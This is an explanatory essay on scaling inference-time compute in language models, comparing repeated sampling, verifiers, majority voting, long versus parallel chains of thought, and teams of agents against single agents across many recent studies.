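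A verifier is anything that can tell a correct attempt from a wrong one. A proof checker such as Lean is close to perfect because any proof it accepts is valid, although someone still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended claim. With a perfect verifier, the success rate equals coverage. If the verifier sometimes rejects correct attempts, the system needs more attempts but doesn't return wrong answers. Much of mathematics and some programming have nearly perfect verifiers, and Sotala's premise about trains of thought holds well there.

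Most verifiers also accept some wrong answers. Suppose a test suite passes every correct program and 1% of the wrong ones, and the system submits the first program that passes. The outcome then depends heavily on how hard the problem is:

| Chance that one attempt is right | Average number of attempts until one passes | Chance that the passing program is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 99% |
| 1% | 50 | 50% |
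| 0.01% | 99 | 1% |

The last column doesn't depend on how many attempts the system may make. More attempts make it likelier that some program passes, but if the verifier accepts a fraction *t* of correct attempts and *f* of wrong ones, the share of accepted attempts that are correct remains

*tp* / (*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

On a set of easy and hard problems, false positives therefore make up most of the new passes as the number of attempts grows. The easy problems pass within a few attempts, almost always with correct programs. The problems that first pass after fifty or a hundred attempts are mostly hard, and most of the programs that pass are wrong.

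*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studies repeated attempts on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. It used HumanEval's original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to check which programs worked. When wrong programs that passed the verifier were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with no penalty for making more attempts. Some weak models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o with any number of attempts, because too many of their passing programs were wrong.

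Iyengar's data on the same tasks seem to contradict this. Only 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the original tests, compared with 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Both findings can be true, because a strong model writes few wrong programs, but the ones it does write are nearly correct. If the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, then at these rates 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's.

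Test suites have other flaws. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave different results on the same program. In CodeContests, 35 of the 122 problems they checked had tests that failed at least one solution listed as correct. In mathematics, a match with the known answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found right answers reached by wrong steps at every number of attempts, and more of them on harder problems.

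### Majority voting

If no verifier is available, a system can return the most common answer. This method, called majority voting, works well when the wrong attempts are spread across many different answers. If 40% of attempts reach the right answer and no wrong answer gets more than 10%, a vote over 100 attempts will almost always select the right answer, even though most attempts are wrong.

But suppose 40% of attempts give the right answer, 45% agree on one particular wrong answer, and the rest scatter. Voting over 100 attempts picks the right answer only about 29% of the time, over 1,000 about 4%, and over 10,000 practically never, even though coverage, the chance that at least one attempt is right, passes 99% after ten attempts. More votes identify the model's most common answer more reliably, so when that answer is wrong, they make the error more likely.

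Bay and Yearick measured both effects in 256 attempts by a small Llama model at each of 500 MATH problems. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. Voting, which needs no verifier, raised this to 45% by about 64 attempts, and more attempts hardly changed it. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one right attempt, rose to 88%. On more than half of the problems that voting got right, most attempts were wrong, but their wrong answers differed from one another. On about 43% of all problems, the right answer was among the 256 attempts but lost the vote.

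Making many attempts without a verifier improves accuracy, but only up to the share of problems on which the model's most likely answer is already correct. Exceeding that limit requires a better model or a way to judge attempts by more than how often they agree.

### Shared blind spots

Attempts by one model are independent only in the sense that, on a given problem, one failure doesn't change the odds of the next attempt. Bay and Yearick compared five runs of 256 attempts and found that the success rate on each problem barely changed between runs. But all the attempts use the same weights, so a missing technique or a false belief lowers the odds of every attempt. The 256 attempts typically produced only about thirteen distinct answers.

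Mixing different models helps less than one might expect because models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B across the 128 MATH problems, and each model solved the same 38 less than 5% of the time. A mixture of the two gained 1.6 percentage points, compared with the 5 it would have gained if they had failed independently. SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 software problems, includes 26 that none of 175 different submitted systems solved.

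The same thing happens when language models judge answers. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to a set of MATH problems were accepted by at least six of eight judges, so asking more judges mostly repeated the mistake. Extra judgments can still help. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, using the majority of nine judgments instead of a single judgment raised the final success rate by 4.8 points at 64 attempts.

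A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the loss. If the errors of *n* voters have an average correlation *r*, their average is only as reliable as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent voters. Bay and Yearick apply it to nine judge models with an average correlation of 0.39, which are worth about two independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring the total above 2.6.

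### Questions on which extra attempts are wasted

Problems differ so much that the number of attempts that suits a whole test is wrong for most of its questions. Wang, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking*, compared the single number of attempts that gave the best overall score with the smallest number that gave the best result on each question. They tested 84 combinations of four models, seven sets of questions and three ways of choosing an answer, with up to 128 attempts. In 79 combinations, the average question needed fewer attempts than the single number, and in 78 it needed less than half as many.

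Extra attempts change nothing on questions the model always gets right or always gets wrong. On some others, they make the result worse, as in the voting example, or have no clear trend. The questions that steadily improve push up the shared number of attempts, so the rest get more attempts than they need. Questions the model never solves count as needing only one attempt, so part of the apparent efficiency comes from questions it fails. The models were also small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Still, the result fits the coverage formula, which predicts that most of the benefit goes to questions with a low but not negligible success rate.

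A system can avoid some of the waste by stopping as soon as a verifier accepts an answer. Iyengar found that this kept the same success rate on programming problems with 5 to 25% less computation. But the system has to wait for results before starting more attempts, which loses some of the speed of working in parallel. Wang and colleagues avoid the wait with a small predictor. Before any attempt begins, it uses the model's internal representation of the question to estimate how many attempts to make. This cut both running time and memory use by more than half, with less than 2% change in performance.

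Extra attempts help particularly little on factual questions. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, had five models answer factual questions without a search engine and took a majority vote over up to 15 attempts. For most models, accuracy barely changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the exception, but even it gained only 4% on one of the two question sets with 15 times the computation.

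Hallucinations, meaning wrong answers rather than no answer, became rarer in every model, falling by about 8% for GPT-5-mini and over 15% for a model derived from DeepSeek-R1. Zhao and colleagues then looked at the questions where a single attempt gave a wrong answer and the vote of 15 did not. In four of the five models, the system declined to answer in 74% to 99% of these cases rather than giving the right answer. Gemini was again the exception, with 56% on one set and 33% on the other. A likely reason is that "I don't know" is the same answer every time, while guesses at a date or a name vary, so "I don't know" gets the most votes.

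A system that declines to answer is often better than one that invents an answer, but declining doesn't mean that the system has more information. Zhao and colleagues prove that no amount of computation on a fixed model can add information about a fact beyond what the model and the question contain. If a model never learned someone's birthday, running a thousand copies of it won't supply the date. More attempts can only help with facts that the model has stored but often fails to retrieve.

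### Merging attempts instead of counting them

Voting uses little of each attempt beyond its final answer. A model could instead read several attempts and write a new solution, taking a correct step from one and identifying an error in another. It could find a correct answer that only one attempt reached, or that none did.

*PaCoRe* (2026) describes a model with 8 billion parameters trained to build on its own earlier attempts at a problem. In each round, it produces many attempts in parallel, which the system shortens to brief messages. The next round's attempts start from the original question and those messages. Because the full attempts don't carry over, the system can generate millions of tokens while the model's input grows little from round to round. Scores on all seven benchmarks rose from the lowest compute setting to the highest. On one benchmark, the score rose from 88.1 to 94.5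 as the number of tokens increased from 243,000 to about 1.8 million.

The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes another model that uses the method. The model's developers trained it by giving it 16 to 24 earlier attempts at a question and rewarding a correct new answer. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly some of the time after seeing the earlier attempts, but not every time, so that it couldn't succeed simply by copying. In recursive aggregation, a model combines small groups of attempts into new ones, then combines those, and so on.

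Merging adds serial depth because the model can't start the new solution until the earlier attempts are finished. Suppose 16 attempts each take 10,000 tokens. If the system takes a vote, the longest chain of dependent tokens is still 10,000, and counting the votes adds only a few steps. If the model instead reads the attempts and writes another 10,000 tokens, the longest chain doubles to 20,000, and a third round makes it 30,000. When merging beats voting, the improvement may come from the extra rounds of reasoning as much as from the number of attempts. To separate these effects, an experiment would also have to let a single attempt run to 20,000 or 30,000 tokens.

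## One long chain of reasoning against many short ones at equal cost

Repeated-sampling experiments measure how much extra attempts help, but not what one longer attempt would have achieved with the same number of tokens. Whether parallel compute can substitute for deeper reasoning depends on that comparison. Researchers have made it many times since 2025, and their results conflict. In some experiments one long chain of thought does much better than many short ones, but in others it does worse than many short ones, or even than a single short one.

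### Finding the far end of a path

*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) proves that one long chain outperforms many short ones on a puzzle about networks. The solver gets a shuffled list of connections between points, a starting point and two targets. It has to say which target can be reached from the start. Exactly one can, so guessing is right half the time.

Take twelve points with these connections:

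3–12, 9–2, 10–6, 7–5, 1–8, 4–9, 12–1, 11–2, 3–10, 7–11

The start is 4 and the targets are 5 and 6. The only path from 4 goes through 9, 2, 11 and 7 to 5, so the answer is 5. Finding it took five steps, each depending on the result of the one before. The other six points form a separate path from 8 to 6.

Now suppose a chain of thought has room for only two steps. It reaches point 2 without finding anything that indicates whether the path ends at 5 or 6. A thousand such chains all stop at point 2 and guess, so their majority vote is still right only half the time. Looking up other points first doesn't help. For two paths of *L* points each, Mirtaheri and colleagues prove that a chain that looks up the neighbours of at most (*L* − 2)/2 points is right exactly half the time, whichever points it looks up, while *L* − 1 lookups are always enough.

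The main theorem is about transformers rather than lookups. If the chain's length can grow polynomially with the number of points, a transformer can run an ordinary search and solve every such puzzle. If each chain has constant length, a majority vote over any polynomial number of chains stays near chance on some networks, however large the networks get.

The proof turns the whole vote into one circuit. Each short chain makes a constant number of passes through a fixed number of layers, so it stays within TC0, the class of fixed-depth circuits with majority gates. Running many chains side by side makes the circuit wider but no deeper, and the vote adds a single majority gate. The chains' random choices don't help either, because some fixed set of random bits works for all inputs of a given size. If the vote reliably beat chance, a TC0 circuit could decide whether any two points in a network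 are connected.

Theorists don't expect such a circuit to exist, but nobody has ruled it out. The proof assumes that TC0 doesn't contain all of L, the class of problems a program can solve with memory that grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. Connectivity is among the hardest problems in L, so if TC0 circuits could solve it, they could solve every problem in L.

Processors could also solve the puzzle in parallel by merging connections in pairs, such as turning 4–9 and 9–2 into 4–2. This would link 4 to 5 in three rounds instead of five. But the processors would have to share results between rounds, which chains that only vote don't do. So the theorem rules out replacing the long chain with a vote, but it doesn't rule out parallel methods that share results along the way.

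### How a slightly shorter chain can cost a thousand attempts

That theorem compares extreme cases, and it shows only that the number of short chains must grow faster than any polynomial. The exponential gap in the paper's subtitle comes from a different network, a row of *d* junctions with two routes from each to the next, one twice as long as the other. The two routes look the same from the junction, so a chain just long enough to follow the shortest path has to guess the shorter route every time. Its chance of reaching the end is at most 1 in 2^*d*.

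With ten junctions, a short chain has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching a target. Reaching a target proves the answer, so a system that checks for this needs about a thousand chains. A plain vote needs about a million, because the failed chains vote at random and the few successful ones have to produce a margin larger than that random variation. On this puzzle, a single chain with three times as many tokens can turn back after each wrong choice and always reaches a target, so tripling the length of one chain achieves about as much as running a thousand short chains and checking them.

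This result depends on the simplifying assumption that a chain can explore only outward from points it has already visited. Mirtaheri and colleagues give reasons to expect this of transformers but do not prove it.

Their experiments fit the assumption. They trained small four-layer transformers on similar networks that also had dead ends. Some models learned to write only the shortest route, some learned to write a direct route that might not be the shortest, and some learned to write every point that a search visited, including wrong turns. On the largest networks, the models that wrote out the search always found a valid route, compared with 11% and 0% for the other two kinds. The shortest-route models evidently chose at random at the junctions, since their success over many attempts on smaller networks followed the coverage formula. For the same total number of tokens, one longer search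 always beat several shorter ones.

Three larger models, each with 32 billion parameters, behaved similarly on a small network. They did little better than chance until their chains reached roughly a thousand tokens, many of which described their approach. Voting over up to 64 chains helped only after that point. Once the chains were long enough, adding more of them was a better use of tokens than lengthening them.

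### Adding up a long list

A puzzle designed to defeat short chains is weak evidence about how they perform on ordinary work. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple but tedious task. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of many five-letter words. In every turn it receives one or more of the words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. The task requires accuracy over many steps, but no outside knowledge or planning.

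If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake, its chance of completing *H* steps is *p*^*H*. The length at which that chance falls to *s* is therefore

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

A model that is 99% accurate per step has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error, and at 99.9% it has the same chance of completing 693. An improvement that is barely visible on a test of single steps therefore lets the model complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

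Real models did worse than the formula. Sinha and colleagues tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, giving them one word per turn and not letting them reason before answering. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes by turn 15. Larger models stayed accurate for considerably more turns, although the task required no extra knowledge.

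Accuracy fell over time partly because models made more errors after seeing their own earlier ones. Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors. Models made more errors at turn 100 when that share was higher, even models with over 200 billion parameters that were nearly perfect when the history was correct. Qwen3 models trained to think before answering didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their training rewarded success rather than a likely continuation of the text, or because their earlier thinking was no longer in their context.

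Thinking also let models do more in one turn. Without written steps, no model could reliably add more than six numbers at once, not even Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. With thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro added 120 numbers, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176, all with at least 80% accuracy.

An appendix compares writing a chain of thought with voting over many direct answers that together use as many tokens as an average chain. Gemma 3 12B received two words per turn and was tested both ways. Voting did slightly better than a single direct answer but much worse than the chain of thought. It also did worse than a larger model that answered directly, which counts against the idea that large models are more reliable simply because they average over redundant internal circuits.

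Limited depth alone can't explain this, because addition is highly parallel. Sinha and colleagues themselves note that a sum lies within TC0. A hundred copies could divide the work by each adding two numbers and passing on the results, but in a vote every copy attempts the whole turn by itself. When Sinha and colleagues replaced the numbers with small matrices to multiply, a task that theorists think requires more depth as the number of matrices grows, no model could multiply even two without written steps. Yet multiplying two of these matrices takes only eight multiplications and four additions, so there too the models failed well before depth should have stopped them.

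### Telling a model to go on

In the experiments so far, the model used a longer chain to do more of the task. Another way to get a longer chain is to let a model finish and then tell it to continue.

In *The Sequential Edge*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) gave five open models competition problems from the American exam AIME and graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond. In the parallel condition, a model wrote three, six or nine independent solutions, and a vote among them decided the answer. In the sequential condition, it wrote the same number one after another and was told each time to review its previous reasoning and look for errors. Each solution could use up to 4,096 tokens in both conditions.

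The sequential method scored higher in 43 of 45 comparisons, tied in one and narrowly lost the other. The largest gap was on AIME 2025, where Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% with six successive steps and 30.0% with six independent attempts. On GPQA, the lead was often only one to four points.

The limit of 4,096 tokens probably explains much of this. Competition problems often need more tokens than that, and an independent attempt that hits the limit is lost, while a sequential chain can continue in its next step. The individual scores are also imprecise. Each AIME exam has only 30 problems, and for two settings the sequential score in the paper's main results is 10 points higher than the best sequential score for the same setting in its comparison of voting methods. The sequential advantage is consistent across models, but its size is uncertain.

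Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, found the opposite with models that had already finished thinking. Whenever a model was about to stop, they blocked the marker that ends its thinking and added the word "Wait". *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) calls this budget forcing and reports that performance rises with it, at least to some extent. Ghosal and colleagues used it to extend thinking much further, on three small models derived from DeepSeek-R1.

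On GSM-8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the smallest model normally used 385 reasoning tokens and answered 82.2% of the problems correctly. Extending its reasoning to 1,100 tokens raised accuracy to 87.3%, but at almost 16,000 tokens accuracy fell to 70.3%, a decline Ghosal and colleagues call *overthinking*. When the same model spent 16,000 tokens on independent attempts of normal length and the answer was chosen by vote, accuracy rose to about 92%. Extended reasoning also eventually lowered accuracy on the other problem sets and with the other two models, while parallel attempts maintained or improved it.

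They attribute overthinking to growing randomness, because the model's final answers to the same question became more varied as they forced it to keep thinking. A little variety can help when the model's usual answer is wrong, since it sometimes produces the right one, but a lot of variety makes it miss questions it would otherwise get right. They conclude that even the early gains are largely an illusion, which goes too far, because a model that finds and corrects a mistake after 700 more tokens would also produce more varied answers at first. Accuracy clearly declines later, but by the end the smallest model was thinking for about forty times its normal length on GSM-8K and about six times on harder problems from MATH, which its training had probably not prepared it to do.

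Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, let models think for as long as they liked and then asked them to answer again, up to eight solutions in a row. They tested Qwen3, models derived from DeepSeek-R1, and Gemini 2.5 on AIME 2025 and on 167 programming problems. Independent solutions did better than successive ones in both. They then tested three possible reasons:

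- **The vote.** Only the parallel method combined its solutions, so Gu and colleagues also combined the successive ones. On programming this narrowed the gap but didn't close it, and on mathematics it brought no gain.
- **Longer input.** A model that answers again has more text to read. But when they put up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code before a problem, Gemini 2.5 Flash did no worse.
- **Less exploration.** Successive solutions were more alike than independent ones. On one mathematics problem, Qwen3-14B assumed that cubes are spread evenly over all remainders and answered 147. In the next solution it made the same assumption in almost the same words and answered 147 again. The correct answer was 735.

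Gu and colleagues consider the lack of exploration a main cause. Inside Qwen3-14B they found attention heads that copied patterns from earlier solutions, whether or not those were correct. The models also reasoned less on later solutions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, when given the full history, eventually used fewer than 2,000 thinking tokens on average.

Successive attempts caught up with independent ones for two of three models when Gu and colleagues showed the models how their programs had failed the hidden tests. A user wouldn't normally have those tests, but the result suggests that the earlier chains stalled because the models had no new information to work with.

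### Why the results conflict

"Short" means different things across these experiments. In the network puzzle, a short chain ended before it could reach the target, and in the running-sum vote the model wrote no steps at all. Many of Sharma and Chopra's attempts were probably unfinished too. Running more attempts helps little in these cases, because they all stop too early. In Ghosal's and Gu's experiments, the models stopped on their own, and the short attempts were complete solutions. Most of their remaining errors were presumably slips or bad choices of approach, which a fresh attempt often avoids.

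The benefit of a longer chain also depends on whether the model has learned to use the extra length. Mirtaheri and colleagues took a model that wrote direct routes and trained it further on its own successful attempts. Over four rounds, its success rate on mid-sized networks rose from 21% to 92%, and its chains grew longer without its being told to write more. These chains grew because length helped in training, unlike chains that are extended by repeatedly adding "Wait".

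Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, trained a 36-billion-parameter model in the skill that Gu's models lacked. It learned to write a program, judge whether it was correct, and revise it accordingly. On 456 hard competition problems, a single attempt of about 60,000 tokens solved 34%. With 160,000 tokens, successive revision solved about 49% and parallel attempts about 45%, and revision stayed ahead at every token budget they compared. Revision levelled off at 55% after about 500,000 tokens. Running 16 revision chains in parallel raised the result to 61% but used 7.6 million tokens per problem.

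| Experiment | How the long chain continued | What was equal | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirtaheri and colleagues, networks | Searched on from where it was | Tokens | One long chain |
| Sinha and colleagues, running sums | Wrote out the steps | Tokens | One long chain |
| Sharma and Chopra, exam questions | Reviewed its last, often cut-off attempt | Token limits | One long chain |
| Ghosal and colleagues, mathematics | Went on after it had finished | Tokens | Many short chains |
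| Gu and colleagues, mathematics and programming | Answered again with earlier answers in view | Number of solutions | Many short chains |
| Zhang and colleagues, programming | Revised after a check it had trained for | Tokens | One long chain, and both together did best |

The structure of the task also matters. In the network puzzle, every step depends on the one before, so nothing makes up for a missing step. A competition problem may need only a moderate number of dependent steps once the solver has found the right idea, and independent attempts are more likely than one long chain to include different ideas. A sum can be split into parts and computed in parallel, but voting doesn't use this because each attempt still computes the whole sum.

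"Equal cost" also has several meanings. Gu and colleagues matched the number of solutions, so their sequential side probably used fewer tokens, which may explain some of its disadvantage. Matching the number of tokens instead favours the long chain. *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (2026) points out that with ordinary attention each new token takes more computation than the last, because the model looks back over everything written so far. Excluding the question, a token in a chain of 64,000 looks back over 32,000 others on average, while a token in a chain of 4,000 looks back over only 2,000. Sixteen of the shorter chains therefore contain as many tokens as the long one but need only a sixteenth of the attention computation.

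Parallel attempts have an advantage when wall-clock time must be equal, because sixteen chains can run at once, while a single chain sixteen times as long takes at least sixteen times as long to run. This comparison is the closest to Sotala's argument, which is about adding processors. Parallel attempts then only have to improve on a single attempt, even if they aren't the best use of tokens. In Zhang's experiment they improved on it, from 34% to about 45%, although the checks that ranked them also added some serial depth.

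Coverage rises more and more slowly once only hard problems remain, and *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) concludes that further progress requires more computation per answer.

### Newer models, priced in dollars

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, compared the methods on newer models in October 2026 and charged for every call, including those that judged or criticised an answer. Only two of their five inexpensive models had room in their input for a full critique, so the evidence on revision is thin. The better of the two, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, gave these results on 60 competition mathematics problems, next to a stronger model that answered once:

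| Method | Problems solved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Flash, one answer | 46 | $0.051 |
| Flash, one answer with critique and revision | 48 | $0.096 |
| Flash, vote over three answers | 50 | $0.144 |
| Flash, three answers and a judge | 52 | $0.176 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one answer | 57 | $0.103 |

Each answer could run to 131,072 tokens, so the chains were already long, and the results resemble those of Gu and colleagues. Revision gained two problems. In one, the model corrected a wrong answer, and in the other, it had given no answer the first time. Parallel attempts gained more but also cost more, and with 60 problems the differences between the Flash methods could be chance. Opus 5.5 solved more problems than any Flash method and cost less than the vote, although both parallel methods were cheaper than Opus at DeepSeek's off-peak rates, which are about half its peak rates.

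On programming problems, making two attempts and keeping the one that passed more of the published example tests raised the five models' average score by 6.2 percentage points and lost no problems. Revision gained nothing and lost one problem. As in Gu's experiment, a model that only rereads its own work gets little new information, whereas even a few tests help choose between finished programs.

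Revision did the most harm on tasks where the model operates apps and its actions have lasting effects. When Yang and colleagues had Flash review its progress and add advice for itself after every two steps, it completed 55 of 160 tasks, down from 78. Parallel attempts are harder to arrange on such tasks because a system can't simply discard an attempt that has already sent a message or deleted a file. So Yang and colleagues had the models draft several plans and carry out only one. That helped Flash slightly, but the five models' average score fell by more than four points, largely because some often failed to produce a usable plan or choice.

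## Teams of agents compared with a single agent

Agents that work independently waste much of what they find. When one finds that an approach fails, the others may still spend hours on it, and when one gets halfway to a solution and then goes wrong, no other agent can continue from the halfway point. Agents that exchange messages can share these partial results. They can also divide up a task, check each other's work and together take in more material than fits into one model's context window, the most text it can read at once.

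Shared partial results can be worth a great deal. Suppose a task has six stages, and an agent has a 30% chance of getting through each one. A single agent completes all six about once in 1,400 attempts, and with five independent agents the chance that at least one succeeds is still only 0.4%. But suppose that whenever one of the five gets through a stage, it tells the others how, and all five go on from there. At least one of them gets through any given stage 83% of the time, so the team completes all six 33% of the time. It would take about 550 independent agents to do as well. With *k* agents, *m* stages and a chance *q* of passing each stage, independent agents follow the coverage formula with *p* = *q*^*m*, while the team's chance of success is

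(1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*)^*m*.

The team uses breadth to make each stage of a long chain more reliable, but the stages still come one after another, so breadth hasn't replaced serial depth. The calculation also assumes that agents can tell when they have completed a stage and that messages take no time or compute, and neither is always true.

### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

Teams usually use more compute than a single agent, so a higher score may only reflect the extra compute. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), for example, teams with four or five workers outscored a single agent on a set of programming tasks but cost substantially more and took longer. Researchers at Stanford concluded that extra compute accounts for most of the apparent advantage of teams, with important exceptions, according to The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming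 up AI agents is worth the compute*.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to make the comparison fair. The researchers, at Google and MIT, tested nine models on six kinds of task, for a total of 260 combinations of model, task and system. Every system had the same tools and the same cap on the total number of reasoning rounds, which a team had to share among its members. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

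- independent agents, whose outputs the system simply joined together;
- centralised teams, in which an orchestrator, itself an agent, assigned the work and collected the results;
- decentralised teams, in which every agent could message every other;
- hybrid teams, with an orchestrator and some direct messages between workers.

| Task | Success rate of a single agent | Relative change with a team, from the worst kind to the best |
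|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

On average, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent, but the results varied widely between tasks. A question about a company divides naturally. One agent can read the news, another the company's official filings, and a third can study the effects on its operations, while a single agent has to take these in turn and covers each one thinly. Crafting a wall in Minecraft takes three short steps: looking up the recipe, putting six blocks on the grid, and crafting. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft, although any one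 of them could have done the whole job. The team then used much of its budget on messages.

Because a team's members shared the cap, each had fewer successive rounds than the single agent. The experiment therefore traded serial depth for breadth, and on the Minecraft tasks the added breadth didn't make up for the lost depth. Some of the drop in performance must come from poor division of labour, though, since a three-step task would hardly need more rounds than each agent had. The teams also used more compute than the single agent, even though the cap was the same. Kim and colleagues report an overhead of 58% for independent agents and up to 515% for hybrids, or 1.6 to 6.2 times the single agent's tokens. The teams' gains in finance therefore came partly from extra compute, and they did worse in Minecraft despite using more of it.

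Kim and colleagues also derived a rule of thumb from their data that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) tested the rule on customer-service tasks for airlines, shops and telecom companies, where it did not hold up well. The teams' pass rate was on average 30.5 percentage points lower than the single agent's, and teams at best tied with the single agent even where the rule predicted a gain. About three quarters of the loss came from runs that exhausted their budget, so coordination left these teams too little budget for the tasks themselves.

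A model can also learn when to divide a task. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report by Moonshot AI, describes an orchestrator that creates its own subagents as it works, up to 100 according to the company's announcement. Moonshot trained only the orchestrator with reinforcement learning and kept the subagents fixed. Early in training, the orchestrator tends either to do everything itself or to start many subagents without dividing the task usefully. Moonshot therefore added small rewards for starting subagents and for subtasks they finished, and reduced these rewards to zero as training went on.

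Moonshot's budget counts *critical steps*. In every stage, it adds the orchestrator's own steps to those of the slowest subagent:

critical steps = sum over all stages of (orchestrator's steps + most steps by any one subagent).

If the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents, which then take 10, 12 and 30 steps, the stage counts as 31 critical steps, although the system has taken 53 in total. Splitting the longest job into two parallel jobs of 15 steps reduces the count to 16. Critical steps roughly measure serial depth, so the budget limits depth but not breadth, and by design it doesn't match total compute.

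With subagents, Kimi K2.5 finished broad web searches up to 4.5 times faster, and its score for finding all the right items and no wrong ones rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. On BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find online, a single agent scored 60.6% and the team scored 78.4%. Moonshot AI's model card for *Kimi K2.5* also lists a score of 74.9% for a single agent with context management, which keeps the input from filling up. Context management therefore gave a single agent about four fifths of the team's improvement.

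OpenAI's gene study divided the work even further. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease* describes how thousands of agents each examined how mouse brain cells had responded to one genetic change, then searched the literature for explanations. They finished in 32 minutes. The researchers estimate that people would need months to a year to review the same material. Experts who didn't know which system had written each report preferred the distributed agents' reports 75% of the time. On the largest workload, a single agent cited 11 references, while the distributed agents cited more than 700.

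Total compute was almost certainly unequal, since thousands of agents that each search the literature do far more work than one. The single agent also had to handle the whole workload at once. A stronger baseline would have been a single agent that took the genes one at a time, starting each with an empty context. It would presumably have written much the same reports, but over weeks or months. The study is good evidence that parallel agents produce more analysis in less time, but weaker evidence that they improve the analysis of any one gene.

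### Building on each other's discoveries

Many hard problems have no obvious parts to divide among agents. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley, 17 September 2026) examines whether messages between agents help with these problems too. Most of its data come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games without instructions. An agent has to work out the rules by playing, and needs what it learned on earlier levels to pass later ones.

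The agents were identical copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, with no roles and no manager. In a team, each had to declare an approach different from the others' and post its findings, with evidence, to a shared log. It was to adopt another agent's approach only if the results were clearly better, and even then to keep one variation of its own. Park and colleagues ran 64 solo trials of each of 25 games, and 20 trials for each team size. Each agent could take the same number of actions per level, whether it worked alone or in a team.

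Teams of three agents completed 4.6% of the games, compared with 1.4% for the best of three independent agents. Teams of five completed 8.0%, compared with 2.2% for the best of five. It took 13 independent agents to match a team of three and 33 to match a team of five. In one game, LP85, none of the 64 solo trials succeeded, but 13 of the 20 teams of five did.

Park and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they describe this as a task that no single agent can solve. An agent that succeeds about 4% of the time could fail 64 times in a row by chance. Even at that rate, though, at least one of five independent agents would succeed only about a fifth of the time, far below the team's 65%. The overall gain comes from four of the 25 games, so it is also less general than it looks. Neither method ever completed most of the other games, and in seven games the teams made less progress on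 average than independent agents.

The teams used nearly twice as many output tokens as the same number of independent agents, so equal limits per agent didn't give the two methods equal compute. But Park and colleagues also compared the methods by tokens used. To reach the teams' final success rates, independent agents needed 3.8 times as many tokens as a team of three and 4.9 times as many as a team of five. Independent agents did better only at low budgets, up to about 400,000 tokens each, when the teams had spent tokens on coordination but not yet gained much from it.

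The pattern was similar on longer tasks. Four GPT-5.6 Sol agents spent 96 hours making a program that recognises handwritten digits as small as possible while keeping it at least 99.4% accurate. The best team got it down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best independent agent and 2,461 for the best human solution. But teams of two did no better than two independent attempts on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks where it is hard to tell whether a partial solution is any good. That fits the six-stage calculation, in which the whole benefit depends on recognising when somebody has completed a stage.

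In the games, Park and colleagues added more solo runs but didn't let one agent play five times as long. Their results show that parallel agents do better when they can exchange messages, but not how such a team compares with one agent that works for longer. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison on a machine-learning task with a model of 27 billion parameters. When one agent worked for 12 hours instead of six, its average score rose only from 52.0 to 52.7 out of 100. Two agents that worked together for six hours each, or 12 agent-hours in total, scored 5.4 points higher than one six-hour agent. The better of two separate six-hour runs also scored higher than one 12-hour run.

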